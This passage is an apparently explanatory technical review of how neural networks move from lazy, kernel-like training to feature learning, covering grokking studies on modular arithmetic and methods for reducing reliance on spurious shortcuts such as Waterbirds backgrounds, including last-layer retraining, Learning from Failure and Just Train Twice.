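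To test this, they used a model simple enough to analyse. Its inputs have D random coordinates, each with variance 1/D, and the target is y = ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed vector. The network averages N hidden units and multiplies the result by the output scale α:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Only the weights wᵢ train. The constant ε sets how strongly each unit curves, and so how well the starting kernel suits a quadratic target. For a wide network that kernel is

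K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

Linear patterns have eigenvalue 1/D. Quadratic patterns, apart from one that depends only on the input's length, have eigenvalue 2ε²/D² (the appendix derives this; the main text omits the square on ε). With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, a lazy network would learn linear patterns 200 times as fast as quadratic ones. It would also need about D² examples to predict the target well, whereas a network that learns features can do so with a number closer to D. Grokking should therefore occur when the number of examples is between these two.

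The target has no linear part, so any linear function the network learns only fits chance patterns in the training set. Kumar and colleagues tracked this linear component during training. At first, both it and the test loss rose. After one or two thousand epochs, the hidden weights began to line up with β, the linear component shrank, and the test loss fell. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it generalised after a delay (grokking), and with 500 it generalised without a delay.

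After correcting for the effect of α on training speed, the researchers found that raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. At very large α, the network remained at the poor kernel solution. Changing α also controlled grokking on MNIST digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

Kumar and colleagues varied the fit between kernel and task separately, by using eigenvectors of the starting kernel matrix as labels. With the top eigenvector as labels, the network generalised at once. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. A smaller ε, which makes the starting kernel worse for the quadratic target, lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss. They think this is because a network with poor starting features has to learn better ones.

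Earlier explanations attributed grokking to shrinking weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew during training, so shrinking weights can't be the general cause. They suggest that large starting weights delay generalisation by making a network lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

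### How weight decay ends the lazy phase

Lyu and colleagues prove that such a switch happens in smooth networks where multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. They assume that the starting weights have a large scale α, the starting output is zero, and a small weight decay λ pulls all the weights towards zero.

During the early phase, the weights shrink roughly in proportion to αe^(−λt) while their direction hardly changes. The effective output scale is therefore about (αe^(−λt))^L. Weight decay gradually lowers the quantity that keeps the network lazy, until it reaches 1 at

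t = (ln α)/λ.

The theorem holds in the limit of large α. Up to any fixed fraction less than 1 of this time, the network computes nearly the same function as a fixed-kernel model. Soon afterwards, its weights satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data (or, in classification, for the widest margin between the classes). The switch looks sudden because its share of the total time shrinks towards zero as α grows.

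In this early phase, the weights can lose most of their norm, so a researcher who tested for laziness by checking that the weights stay near their starting values would fail to detect it. The kernel also shrinks but keeps nearly the same direction, so the kernel distance that Fort and colleagues used, which ignores size, would stay close to zero.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the result with a model trained on only 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. Their theory predicts that the kernel solution fits those entries and is zero everywhere else, while the late solution recovers the whole table. In their experiment, the model fitted the training entries in about 10 steps and recovered the rest after about a million. With their settings (α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1), the formula gives a switch at about 230,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the observed time.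 This is reasonable agreement, since the theorem describes a limit.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because ReLU isn't smooth, and the first-order conditions don't guarantee that the late solution has the smallest weights. Weight decay isn't always necessary for generalisation, either. Lyu and colleagues report that their modular addition network also generalised without it, but gradually.

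The late solution can also generalise worse than the early one. In a task with 32 training examples, a network's test accuracy reached 100% early in training and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. The early and late phases favour different kinds of solution, and which kind generalises better depends on the data.

### Why a fixed kernel fails at modular addition

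Many architectures memorise first on modular addition. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, trace this to a symmetry of the task. If the names of the numbers were shuffled, the task would be exactly as hard as the original for a network with independent random starting weights. A fixed kernel that respects this symmetry must perform equally well on every shuffled version, including the vast majority that have no arithmetic structure.

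They prove that such a kernel needs training on a constant fraction of all p² pairs to generalise, however large p is. With fewer, its expected squared error on the whole task is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The kernel of a moderately wide network can still fit every training pair, so we would expect a lazy network to memorise here.

Real networks have the same symmetry, but they can adapt their features to the version of the task they are trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer, squared activations and suitably small weights generalises from about p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,000 of the 9,409 pairs, and the required fraction shrinks as p grows.

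The lower bound applies to squared error. A classifier can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy.

They also measured the kernel during training. It changed very little before the network fitted its training data and a great deal afterwards. They used the absolute size of the change, which under cross-entropy loss can keep growing with the outputs even if the features stay the same. The same pattern appeared with the square loss, where this is less of a concern.

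In their abstract, they extend the finding to simple transformers. But Kumar and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, quickly departed from its linearisation and still grokked. They conclude that the move from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### The error left after fitting

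Once a network fits its training data, its hidden layers keep learning only if something causes them to. Two recent theories propose that weight decay does this by preventing the fit from becoming perfect.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides the training of a network with one hidden layer into three stages. In the first, the output layer learns to fit the labels using the hidden layer's random features. This stage is lazy in the narrow sense that the network behaves like a random-feature model. The hidden layer's gradient is the remaining error multiplied by the output weights, so it would be zero if the output layer fitted the labels perfectly. Weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small, which leaves an error roughly proportional to the decay. This error carries information about the labels back to the hidden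 layer.

In the second stage, each hidden unit uses that signal to learn a feature independently of the others. For modular addition with squared activations, Tian proves that each feature is a wave of a single frequency. About 2p such units are enough to solve the task, whereas a memorising network would need p² units, one per pair. Learning these features requires on the order of p log p training pairs, well below Mohamadi and colleagues' p^(5/3). In the third stage, the units interact, and the gradient directs them towards frequencies the network still lacks.

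Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 71. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues did see grokking without weight decay, and Tian suggests this is because plain gradient descent fits the labels slowly enough for the hidden layer to learn from the error in the meantime.

Tian's own results weaken his further claim that memorisation has to come first because it makes the hidden layer's gradient informative. Memorisation is one way to produce a useful gradient, but if the output weights start at zero, the hidden layer gets one almost immediately without it. In his experiments, starting the weights at zero sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks.

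Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, describe the same effect through the tangent kernel. Because λ now stands for weight decay, let Λ be an eigenvalue of the kernel. For the square loss and a fixed kernel, the fraction of each component of the labels that the network fails to fit is

Lλ / (Λ + Lλ)

where L is the same number as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, equal to 2 for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms. Take the earlier example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and let λ = 0.01 in the theory's units. Weight decay then leaves 0.2% of the first component unfitted and 17% of the second. The largest relative errors remain in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

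Those errors then change the kernel. For a single pattern that matters to the task, Pracher and colleagues approximate the change by

dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λΛ

where σ is the remaining error, which is negative when the output falls short of the label, and a measures how strongly that error strengthens the kernel along the pattern. The error increases Λ and weight decay reduces it. When λ is small, both terms are proportional to it, so the delay before generalisation should be proportional to 1/(learning rate × λ). Too much weight decay stops the pattern from growing, or prevents the network from fitting the data at all.

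Pracher and colleagues tested the prediction by training 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. Among those that grokked, the time at which accuracy on new pairs first reached 10% followed the predicted scaling, as did the time to reach 80% in a similar set of transformers. In a separate network, wave-like patterns in the kernel kept sharpening after training accuracy levelled off. The theory assumes that a is positive and nearly constant and that the pattern doesn't interact with others. The researchers fitted the predicted boundaries between outcomes to the same grid of results, so the match there is weaker evidence than the match with the scaling law.

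The scaling law doesn't establish that features changed either. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can also grok, with the same dependence on weight decay.

In a simple example, a linear model has two input coordinates. The second is zero in every training example but not in new ones, and its correct weight is 0. If that weight starts at 10, the model can fit the training data quickly and still make large errors on new inputs. Only weight decay, with coefficient λ, shrinks this weight. Reaching 0.1 takes about 4.6/(learning rate × λ) steps, or about 460,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The kernel never changes, and the weight that decays was set before training, so the model hasn't replaced anything it learned.

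### Changes before test accuracy rises

Several studies contradict the strict form of the lazy-training account of grokking, in which the kernel stays fixed until test accuracy begins to rise.

Pracher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that the kernel can move substantially before generalisation. The internal representations changed later, more closely in step with the rise in test accuracy. The network could therefore still learn useful features late, but the early kernel movement means that it was not lazy while it memorised.

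Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Speeds of Learning* that the representations also start to improve early. They split each network into its final linear layer and everything before it. To judge the representations, they projected them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means better-separated classes.

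Chou and colleagues tracked this number in fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks: modular addition, combining permutations, and finding the sign of the product of three hidden coordinates out of 40. The number fell throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed about 20% to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5% to 50% on test inputs. The last layer's kernel matched the labels much better on training inputs than on test inputs, and this gap peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100%. They conclude that representations improve slowly from early on, while the last layer adapts faster and overfits.

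The figures for test inputs are more informative, because a network that is memorising its training examples may separate their representations without learning anything general. The lazy account is still a fair approximation at the bottom of the test range, where 5% of the improvement comes before the rise, but not where 50% does. The measured kernel covers only the last layer, so it doesn't show how far the full tangent kernel moved.

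Chou and colleagues also question the evidence from MNIST. Researchers usually produce grokking there by enlarging the starting weights more than fourfold and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that the representations got worse early in this training, and that both the damage and the delay in generalization disappeared under standard settings. This weakens MNIST as an example of a network discovering better features late, even though Kumar and colleagues could control the delay there by changing α.

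Research on how networks learn modular addition also suggests gradual change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises an analysis by Nanda and colleagues of a transformer that learned to add modulo 113 by combining waves. The components of this general algorithm formed before the test loss changed suddenly. For a while, the algorithm coexisted with memorised answers, which added noise that hid its success. Test performance improved sharply during a final cleanup stage, once the general algorithm could compete with the memorised one.

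So the kernel doesn't always stay fixed before grokking, though treating it as fixed can be accurate when α is large. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a network can first reach a solution that generalises badly, which slower feature learning can later replace. The experiments with output scale are the best support for this, because they intervened on training and changed the delay. Lowering α shortened the delay even in the transformer whose linearisation became inaccurate early in training. Laziness is probably better treated as a matter of degree, since α affects how slowly features change even when they are never fixed.

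### Memorisation and shortcuts

These results apply to shortcuts only indirectly, because the early solution in grokking is usually memorisation. Modular addition has no linear shortcut. As Tian notes, for any given answer, each number appears once as the first input and once as the second. The average input is therefore the same for every answer, so a linear classifier based on those averages cannot tell the answers apart. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task produces an early linear function, but it is useless on new data. A background rule in Waterbirds, by contrast, works on every image from the common groups.

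This difference affects what could change the early solution. A memorising network fits every training example, so only weight decay or a small remaining error can change it. Examples that conflict with a shortcut produce a larger error at first, but only until the network memorises them. The network then has a simple rule plus a few hundred special cases, and a preference for small weights might not favour replacing that combination.

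One of Lyu and colleagues' examples shows how the late phase could even strengthen a shortcut. Their network computes Σₖ(uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ, which stays linear in the input even after the network leaves the lazy regime. For classification, the early phase favours the weighted sum with the smallest total of squared weights, while the late phase favours the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to use few coordinates.

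We can apply these two preferences to the earlier model of Waterbirds, with a background coordinate of size 2, a bird coordinate of size 1, and no noise. The table gives each coordinate's share of the output on a matching example.

| Training data | Early solution | Late solution |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the label | Background 80%, bird 20% | Background 100%, bird 0% |
| Some conflicting examples | Background 0%, bird 100% | Background 0%, bird 100% |

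Without conflicting examples, longer training removes what little use the network made of the bird. Both solutions ignore the background when there are conflicting examples, so the switch makes no difference. Real images are noisier and networks can memorise exceptions, but the example shows that leaving the lazy regime doesn't always weaken a shortcut. Whether weight decay helps on real images has to be tested separately.

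Training on less data can also reverse the change. Tian describes earlier work in which a network that had grokked went back to memorising when training continued on a smaller data set.

### Simple statistics and early heuristics

The early solutions in two studies of transformers are more like shortcuts, because each is a simple rule that works part of the time.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a different chain, so a model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. At first the model gave every token the same probability. It then predicted each token according to how often it had appeared so far, and later switched rapidly to the correct method, which uses pairs of neighbouring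 tokens.

For example, suppose that A follows A 90% of the time and B follows B 60% of the time, so that A makes up 80% of the sequence. Giving both tokens equal probability results in a loss of 1 bit per token. Predicting from the overall frequency of each token reduces the loss to 0.72 bits, and predicting from the previous token reduces it to 0.57. The single-token rule achieves about 65% of the possible improvement, but it gives A the higher probability after every B, where B is more likely. Those positions, a fifth of the sequence, act as conflicting examples.

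The order also fits the linear-first account. If each token is written as a list with one entry per possible token, as before, then a token's frequency is a linear function of the input, while counting pairs of tokens requires multiplying entries.

The model stopped relying on the simple rule, so a better solution can replace an early one that partly generalises. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the simple solution may delay the correct one, which resembles gradient starvation. This setting favours replacement more than Waterbirds does, though, because the single-token rule fails far more often than the background rule.

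Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in short programs that set each variable to a number or another variable. If a program sets a = 3, b = a and c = b, the value of c is 3. The model had to follow chains of up to four steps and ignore unrelated ones. It first predicted numbers at random, then relied on a heuristic that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to trace the chains.

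The answers of Wu and colleagues' network changed as if a general method had replaced the heuristic, but they report that the later mechanism inside the network built on the early heuristics rather than discarding them. Training removed the memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' transformer, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned the XOR rule and kept the shortcut in its weights. Good accuracy on examples that conflict with a shortcut can therefore show that a network no longer follows it on similar inputs, but not that the shortcut is gone.

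## What decides whether a network drops a shortcut

A network that starts to classify conflicting examples correctly may have changed in one of three ways. Its hidden layers may no longer carry information about the background. They may still carry that information, but it no longer affects the output. Or the background may still affect the output, but less than the evidence about the bird does.

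Researchers can't tell these outcomes apart from accuracy alone. They can test whether the network still represents the background by training a linear classifier to predict it from the hidden layers. If they then put the same bird on a different background and the output changes, the network is still using the background.

In the lazy account, the hidden features barely change, so they keep any information about the background that they had at the start, and training can only change that information's influence on the output. In the feature-learning account, the network could also lose it.

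### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that much of the problem lies in how the output layer weights the features. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, starting from ImageNet weights. They then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a new one fitted by logistic regression on images from the validation set, which researchers normally use only to choose settings. To balance the four groups, they kept every image from the smallest and sampled equally many from each of the others. They repeated the fit on ten such samples and averaged the weights.

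Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA's hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The frozen layers computed the same features as before, so retraining can't have removed information about the background from them.

In another experiment, they varied how often the background matched the bird in the training images, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The last column is a rough estimate of the background's influence, explained below.

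| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background | Estimated influence of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 0.2 |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% | 1.9 |

The estimate also relies on their finding that the network's output is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the evidence from the bird follows a bell curve across images, with a standard deviation of 1. For the network to be right on 93.7% of grey images, this evidence must favour the correct label by an average of 1.53. A conflicting background must subtract 0.89 to lower accuracy to 73.8%. A matching background would add 0.89, giving 99.2% accuracy. This is close to the 96.3% and 99.3% that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for an ordinary network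 on the two matching groups.

By this estimate, removing the conflicting examples roughly doubled the background's influence but did not change the network's ability to recognise birds. In ordinary training on Waterbirds, the network therefore seems to learn to use the bird while continuing to use the background.

Two things complicate this reading. A network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned the shortcut from those images, yet it also scored just 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore lower accuracy too. The networks also started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned to recognise birds before seeing any Waterbirds images.

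To address the effect of pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images made of two halves. The top half, the shortcut, showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core feature, showed one of a harder pair, which depended on the version: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. Yet a new last layer could still identify the core feature accurately for the digits and the clothes, though not for the cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched in 95% or 99% of the images, a new last layer could identify the core feature in all three versions. So a network can learn a core feature that it doesn't use in its predictions, unless the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder.

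*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard important attributes on the way to the output. Fitting the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, rather than only the last, significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Retraining only the last layer does not always match training the whole network. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. That rose to 34.0% after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images without their usual texture, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images.

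A shortcut that remains in the features can also regain its influence. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance between groups in both the original training set and the images used to retrain the last layer. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy substantially only if the new images were better balanced than the original ones, and lowered it if they were worse balanced. Their measurements didn't support their initial suspicion that retraining helped for another reason, such as the new layer leaving a wider margin between the classes.

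### The number of conflicting examples

Even rare conflicting examples affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks on two ten-class tasks. In Coloured MNIST, each digit usually had its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually had its own type of image distortion. The table gives accuracy on conflicting test images.

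| Training images that match the shortcut | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.2% | 39.4% |
| 98% | 58.1% | 22.7% |
| 99% | 44.8% | 14.2% |
| 99.5% | 28.2% | 10.5% |

The decline is gradual, with no obvious threshold at which networks drop the shortcut. The difficulty of the core feature also matters. With the same 5% of conflicting examples, the networks did almost twice as well on digits as on photographed objects.

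In their preprint *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) report a similar pattern. They added a coloured border to each CIFAR-10 training image and varied the probability that its colour matched the class. After 200 epochs, they tested a small convolutional network on images without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the probability was 0.5, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95, and 10.2% at 1.0. Chance accuracy is 10%.

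The network that reached 78.2% accuracy on images without the border had learned a good deal about the objects, but it still relied on the border. Its score for that reliance was 0.4, on a scale where a perfect shortcut scores 1.0. The accuracy didn't reveal this reliance because these images had no border to mislead the network.

### Remaining loss and the length of training

Conflicting examples push a network away from a shortcut only while they still produce loss. Nam and colleagues found that on tasks where the shortcut was easier to learn than the core feature, the loss on conflicting examples rose at first, then began to fall once the loss on matching examples was near zero. Longer training can help at this stage, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds.

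But the loss can also disappear because the network memorises the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affected performance on conflicting training examples but had little effect on matching ones. Once the network has memorised the exceptions, more training does very little to teach it the core feature, much as in gradient starvation.

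Weight decay could change this because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which memorisation can make large. Suppose the output must be 1 or −1. A background coordinate of size 2 needs a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the sum. Each example that conflicts with the background then needs a correction of 2. If the network makes that correction through a coordinate of size 1 that only that example has, it needs a weight of 2, which adds 4. With 240 conflicting examples, as in Waterbirds, the total is about 960.

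A rule that uses a bird coordinate of size s has a weight-decay penalty of 1/s² and needs no exceptions. If s is 1, this penalty is smaller than the background rule's with even one exception. If s is 0.03, the bird rule's penalty is 1,111, so weight decay favours the background rule with its memorised exceptions. The solution with the smallest penalty would mix the two rules, but the comparison shows which rule weight decay pulls towards. That depends on the number of conflicting examples and on how easily the network can use the core feature.

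### The norm-hierarchy preprint

Truong and Truong propose a general law for when weight decay makes a network abandon a shortcut. They assume that training first reaches a shortcut solution with large weights, and that weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches a solution based on real features. If each step shrinks the squared size of the weights by a fixed fraction, the delay is proportional to

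log(V_shortcut / V_core) / (ηλ)

where the two V's are the squared sizes of the weights in the two solutions, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. This resembles the delay in grokking under weight decay.

The text is inconsistent about its main assumption, which is which solution has the larger weights. Its formal definition gives the shortcut the larger weights, but a later remark and the discussion of language models give it the smaller weights to justify the claim that networks find it first. In the Waterbirds calculation above, either ordering is possible. But the law requires the shortcut to have the larger weights, since otherwise weight decay would favour keeping it.

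The main experiment doesn't support the law either. With the border matching the class 95% of the time, the small network reached these accuracies on images without borders:

| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| Weak, 0.001 to 0.01 | 58–69% |
| Intermediate, 0.05 to 0.3 | 55–58% |
| Strong, 0.5 to 1.0 | 26–44% |

The theory predicts that shortcuts persist under weak decay and give way under intermediate decay, but weak decay did at least as well as intermediate decay. The predicted relation between the delay and 1/λ also failed to appear (r = −0.43). Truong and Truong explain this by adding the condition that the size of the weights must cleanly separate the two solutions. They added this condition to account for their results, so those results can't also serve as a test of it.

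In a ResNet-18, intermediate weight decay gave the best accuracy both with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch. At weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, accuracy was 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% with batch normalisation, and 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% without normalisation. With group normalisation, a variant that doesn't depend on the batch, the weights shrank about as much as with batch normalisation, but accuracy was only 50.5%. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network is dropping a shortcut.

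On Waterbirds, a small convolutional network's worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at every weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0. The pretrained networks of Kirichenko and colleagues reached about 75% with ordinary training. The architectures also differ, but the size of the gap suggests that how easily a network can extract the core feature matters much more here than weight decay.

Weight decay seems more useful when conflicting examples also receive extra weight. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and weight decay on Waterbirds and kept the pair that gave each method the best worst-group accuracy. The best pair for ordinary training had the weakest decay, 0.0001, while the best pair for their own method, which repeats likely conflicting examples, had the strongest, 1. They note that methods of this kind need strong regularisation or early stopping, which keep the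 network from memorising the repeated examples.

### Using early errors to find conflicting examples

Giving conflicting examples more weight is easy if someone has labelled the background of every training image. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test Group DRO, which uses such labels to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. The labels are expensive, so other methods identify likely conflicting examples from the errors a network makes early in training.

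The tangent kernel gives some justification for this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that, in its fixed-kernel model, the expected loss is initially above log 2 for conflicting examples and below it for matching ones. Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss from giving both classes equal probability. The result is about expected loss, so the loss on an individual example can still be on the wrong side of log 2.

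Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased and the other is the network they want to use. For each batch of examples:

1. The biased network takes a step on the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. Each example receives the weight C_B/(C_B + C_D), where C_B and C_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the other network.
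3. The other network takes a step on the cross-entropy loss with these weights.

The gradient of the unusual loss is p^q times that of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.32 for one with p = 0.1. Compared with cross-entropy, the loss therefore gives more relative weight to examples the biased network already gets right, which prolongs the network's early reliance on the shortcut.

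For instance, suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a matching example and 0.05 on a conflicting one, while the other network gives 0.8 and 0.5. The matching example gets a weight of 0.04 and the conflicting one gets 0.81. If 5% of the examples conflict, they carry about as much total weight as the other 95%.

When 99% of Coloured MNIST training images matched the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 50.3% to 74.0%. Accuracy was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training, when Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with standard cross-entropy instead. A biased network trained this way also learns part of the core feature, so its errors become a poor guide to which examples conflict with the shortcut.

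Just Train Twice is simpler. Liu and colleagues used these settings on Waterbirds:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for 60 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 1.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on data in which each image in the error set appears 100 times and every other image once.

Sixty epochs is little training here because the learning rate is so low. With batches of 64, it is about 4,500 steps, but a network at 0.001, the learning rate used for ordinary training, would reach the same product of learning rate and steps in 45 steps, which is less than one epoch. The comparison leaves out the strong weight decay, but it suggests that the first network stops at a stage similar to Sagawa and colleagues' network after one epoch.

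The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 of the 56 images, which made up 19.1% of the set. From these figures and the reported rates for the other groups, it held about 257 images:

| Group | Images in training set | Approximate number in error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

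More than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which don't conflict with the shortcut. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being the rarer class. The network's early tendency to answer "landbird" for everything could produce the same errors. Repeating the error set 100 times still raises the share of conflicting images from 5% to about 39%.

Leaving waterbirds on water out of the error set reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because repeating them helps to balance the classes. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group reduced accuracy only to 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups, and which images it repeats from each group seems to matter little.

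### Results and the need for group labels

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds. The last column gives the result when they chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, tuned for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 72.6% | Not reported |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2% | 78.0% | 44.1% |
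| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | Not reported |

Neither early-error method uses group labels in training, but both depend on them for choosing settings. When settings were chosen without group labels, both methods did worse than the 72.6% for ordinary training, although that figure also came from settings chosen with group labels. One such setting is the number of epochs in the first stage of Just Train Twice. Worst-group accuracy was high when this stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs but dropped when it was much shorter or longer. A practitioner with no group labels would have no direct way to find that range.

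The required number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but 76.0% with half as many.

More recent comparisons account for this requirement more carefully. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods that use group labels for validation, including Just Train Twice, from methods that use none. *ProME* (2026) also sorts methods by their access to group labels, and separates those that use validation labels to choose settings from those that use them to fit part of the model. By that standard, last-layer retraining has an advantage over Just Train Twice because it fits its output layer to the labelled validation images.

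Hill and colleagues studied Automatic Feature Reweighting, which combines the two ideas. It retrains only the last layer, using held-out images from the same source as the training data. Each image is weighted in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct label and γ is an adjustable setting. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. They conclude that the method works mainly because these weights make the groups more balanced. The method doesn't need a network from early in training, because the original network hasn't had a chance to memorise the held-out images.

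*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) also avoids the early phase, identifying conflicting examples by their sensitivity to perturbation after training has converged. It uses no group labels at any stage. Using these examples to rebalance the data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% with ordinary training to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were used. This closes 82% of the gap between ordinary training and training with group labels, compared with 75% for Just Train Twice on the same data set.

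The final accuracies are harder to compare because ordinary training reached 57.3% in one study and 72.6% in the other. But if the signal is reliable, a network that has fitted every training image still responds differently to the conflicting ones, as we would expect if it had memorised them.

### When early errors are a poor guide

Early errors reveal conflicting examples only if the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. Nam and colleagues reversed the Coloured MNIST task, making colour the label and the digit the misleading feature. The losses on matching and conflicting examples were then almost indistinguishable throughout training, but there was little to correct because the network reached 99.97% accuracy on balanced test data. Intermediate cases are more of a problem. A pretrained network may recognise the core feature well enough to classify many conflicting examples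 correctly from the start, yet still rely on the shortcut for difficult images. Its early errors would then omit many of the examples that could reduce this reliance.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. George and colleagues found that networks also learn mislabelled examples late. Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds training labels, about 240, were flipped at random. About 228 of these would belong to images with a matching background. The predictions of an early network that follows the background would disagree with these wrong labels, so Just Train Twice would repeat each mislabelled image 100 times. The other 12 would belong to images with a conflicting background. Their wrong labels would agree with the background, so the method would miss them. If the early network followed only the background, about half of the images in its error set would be mislabelled.

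*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of error by comparing training images with validation images that are known to conflict with the shortcut. It gives more weight to training images whose features and labels fit the validation images. This method doesn't depend on early errors, but it requires group labels for the validation images.

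An error-based method relies on conflicting examples, in which the shortcut and the label disagree, and Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes some exist. Without them, an early network might still misclassify a few images, but giving these more weight would not penalise the shortcut, since it predicts their labels correctly. The network may still represent the core feature, as happened on Waterbirds when every background matched the bird. To make the network use that feature, a practitioner would need conflicting images from outside the training set.
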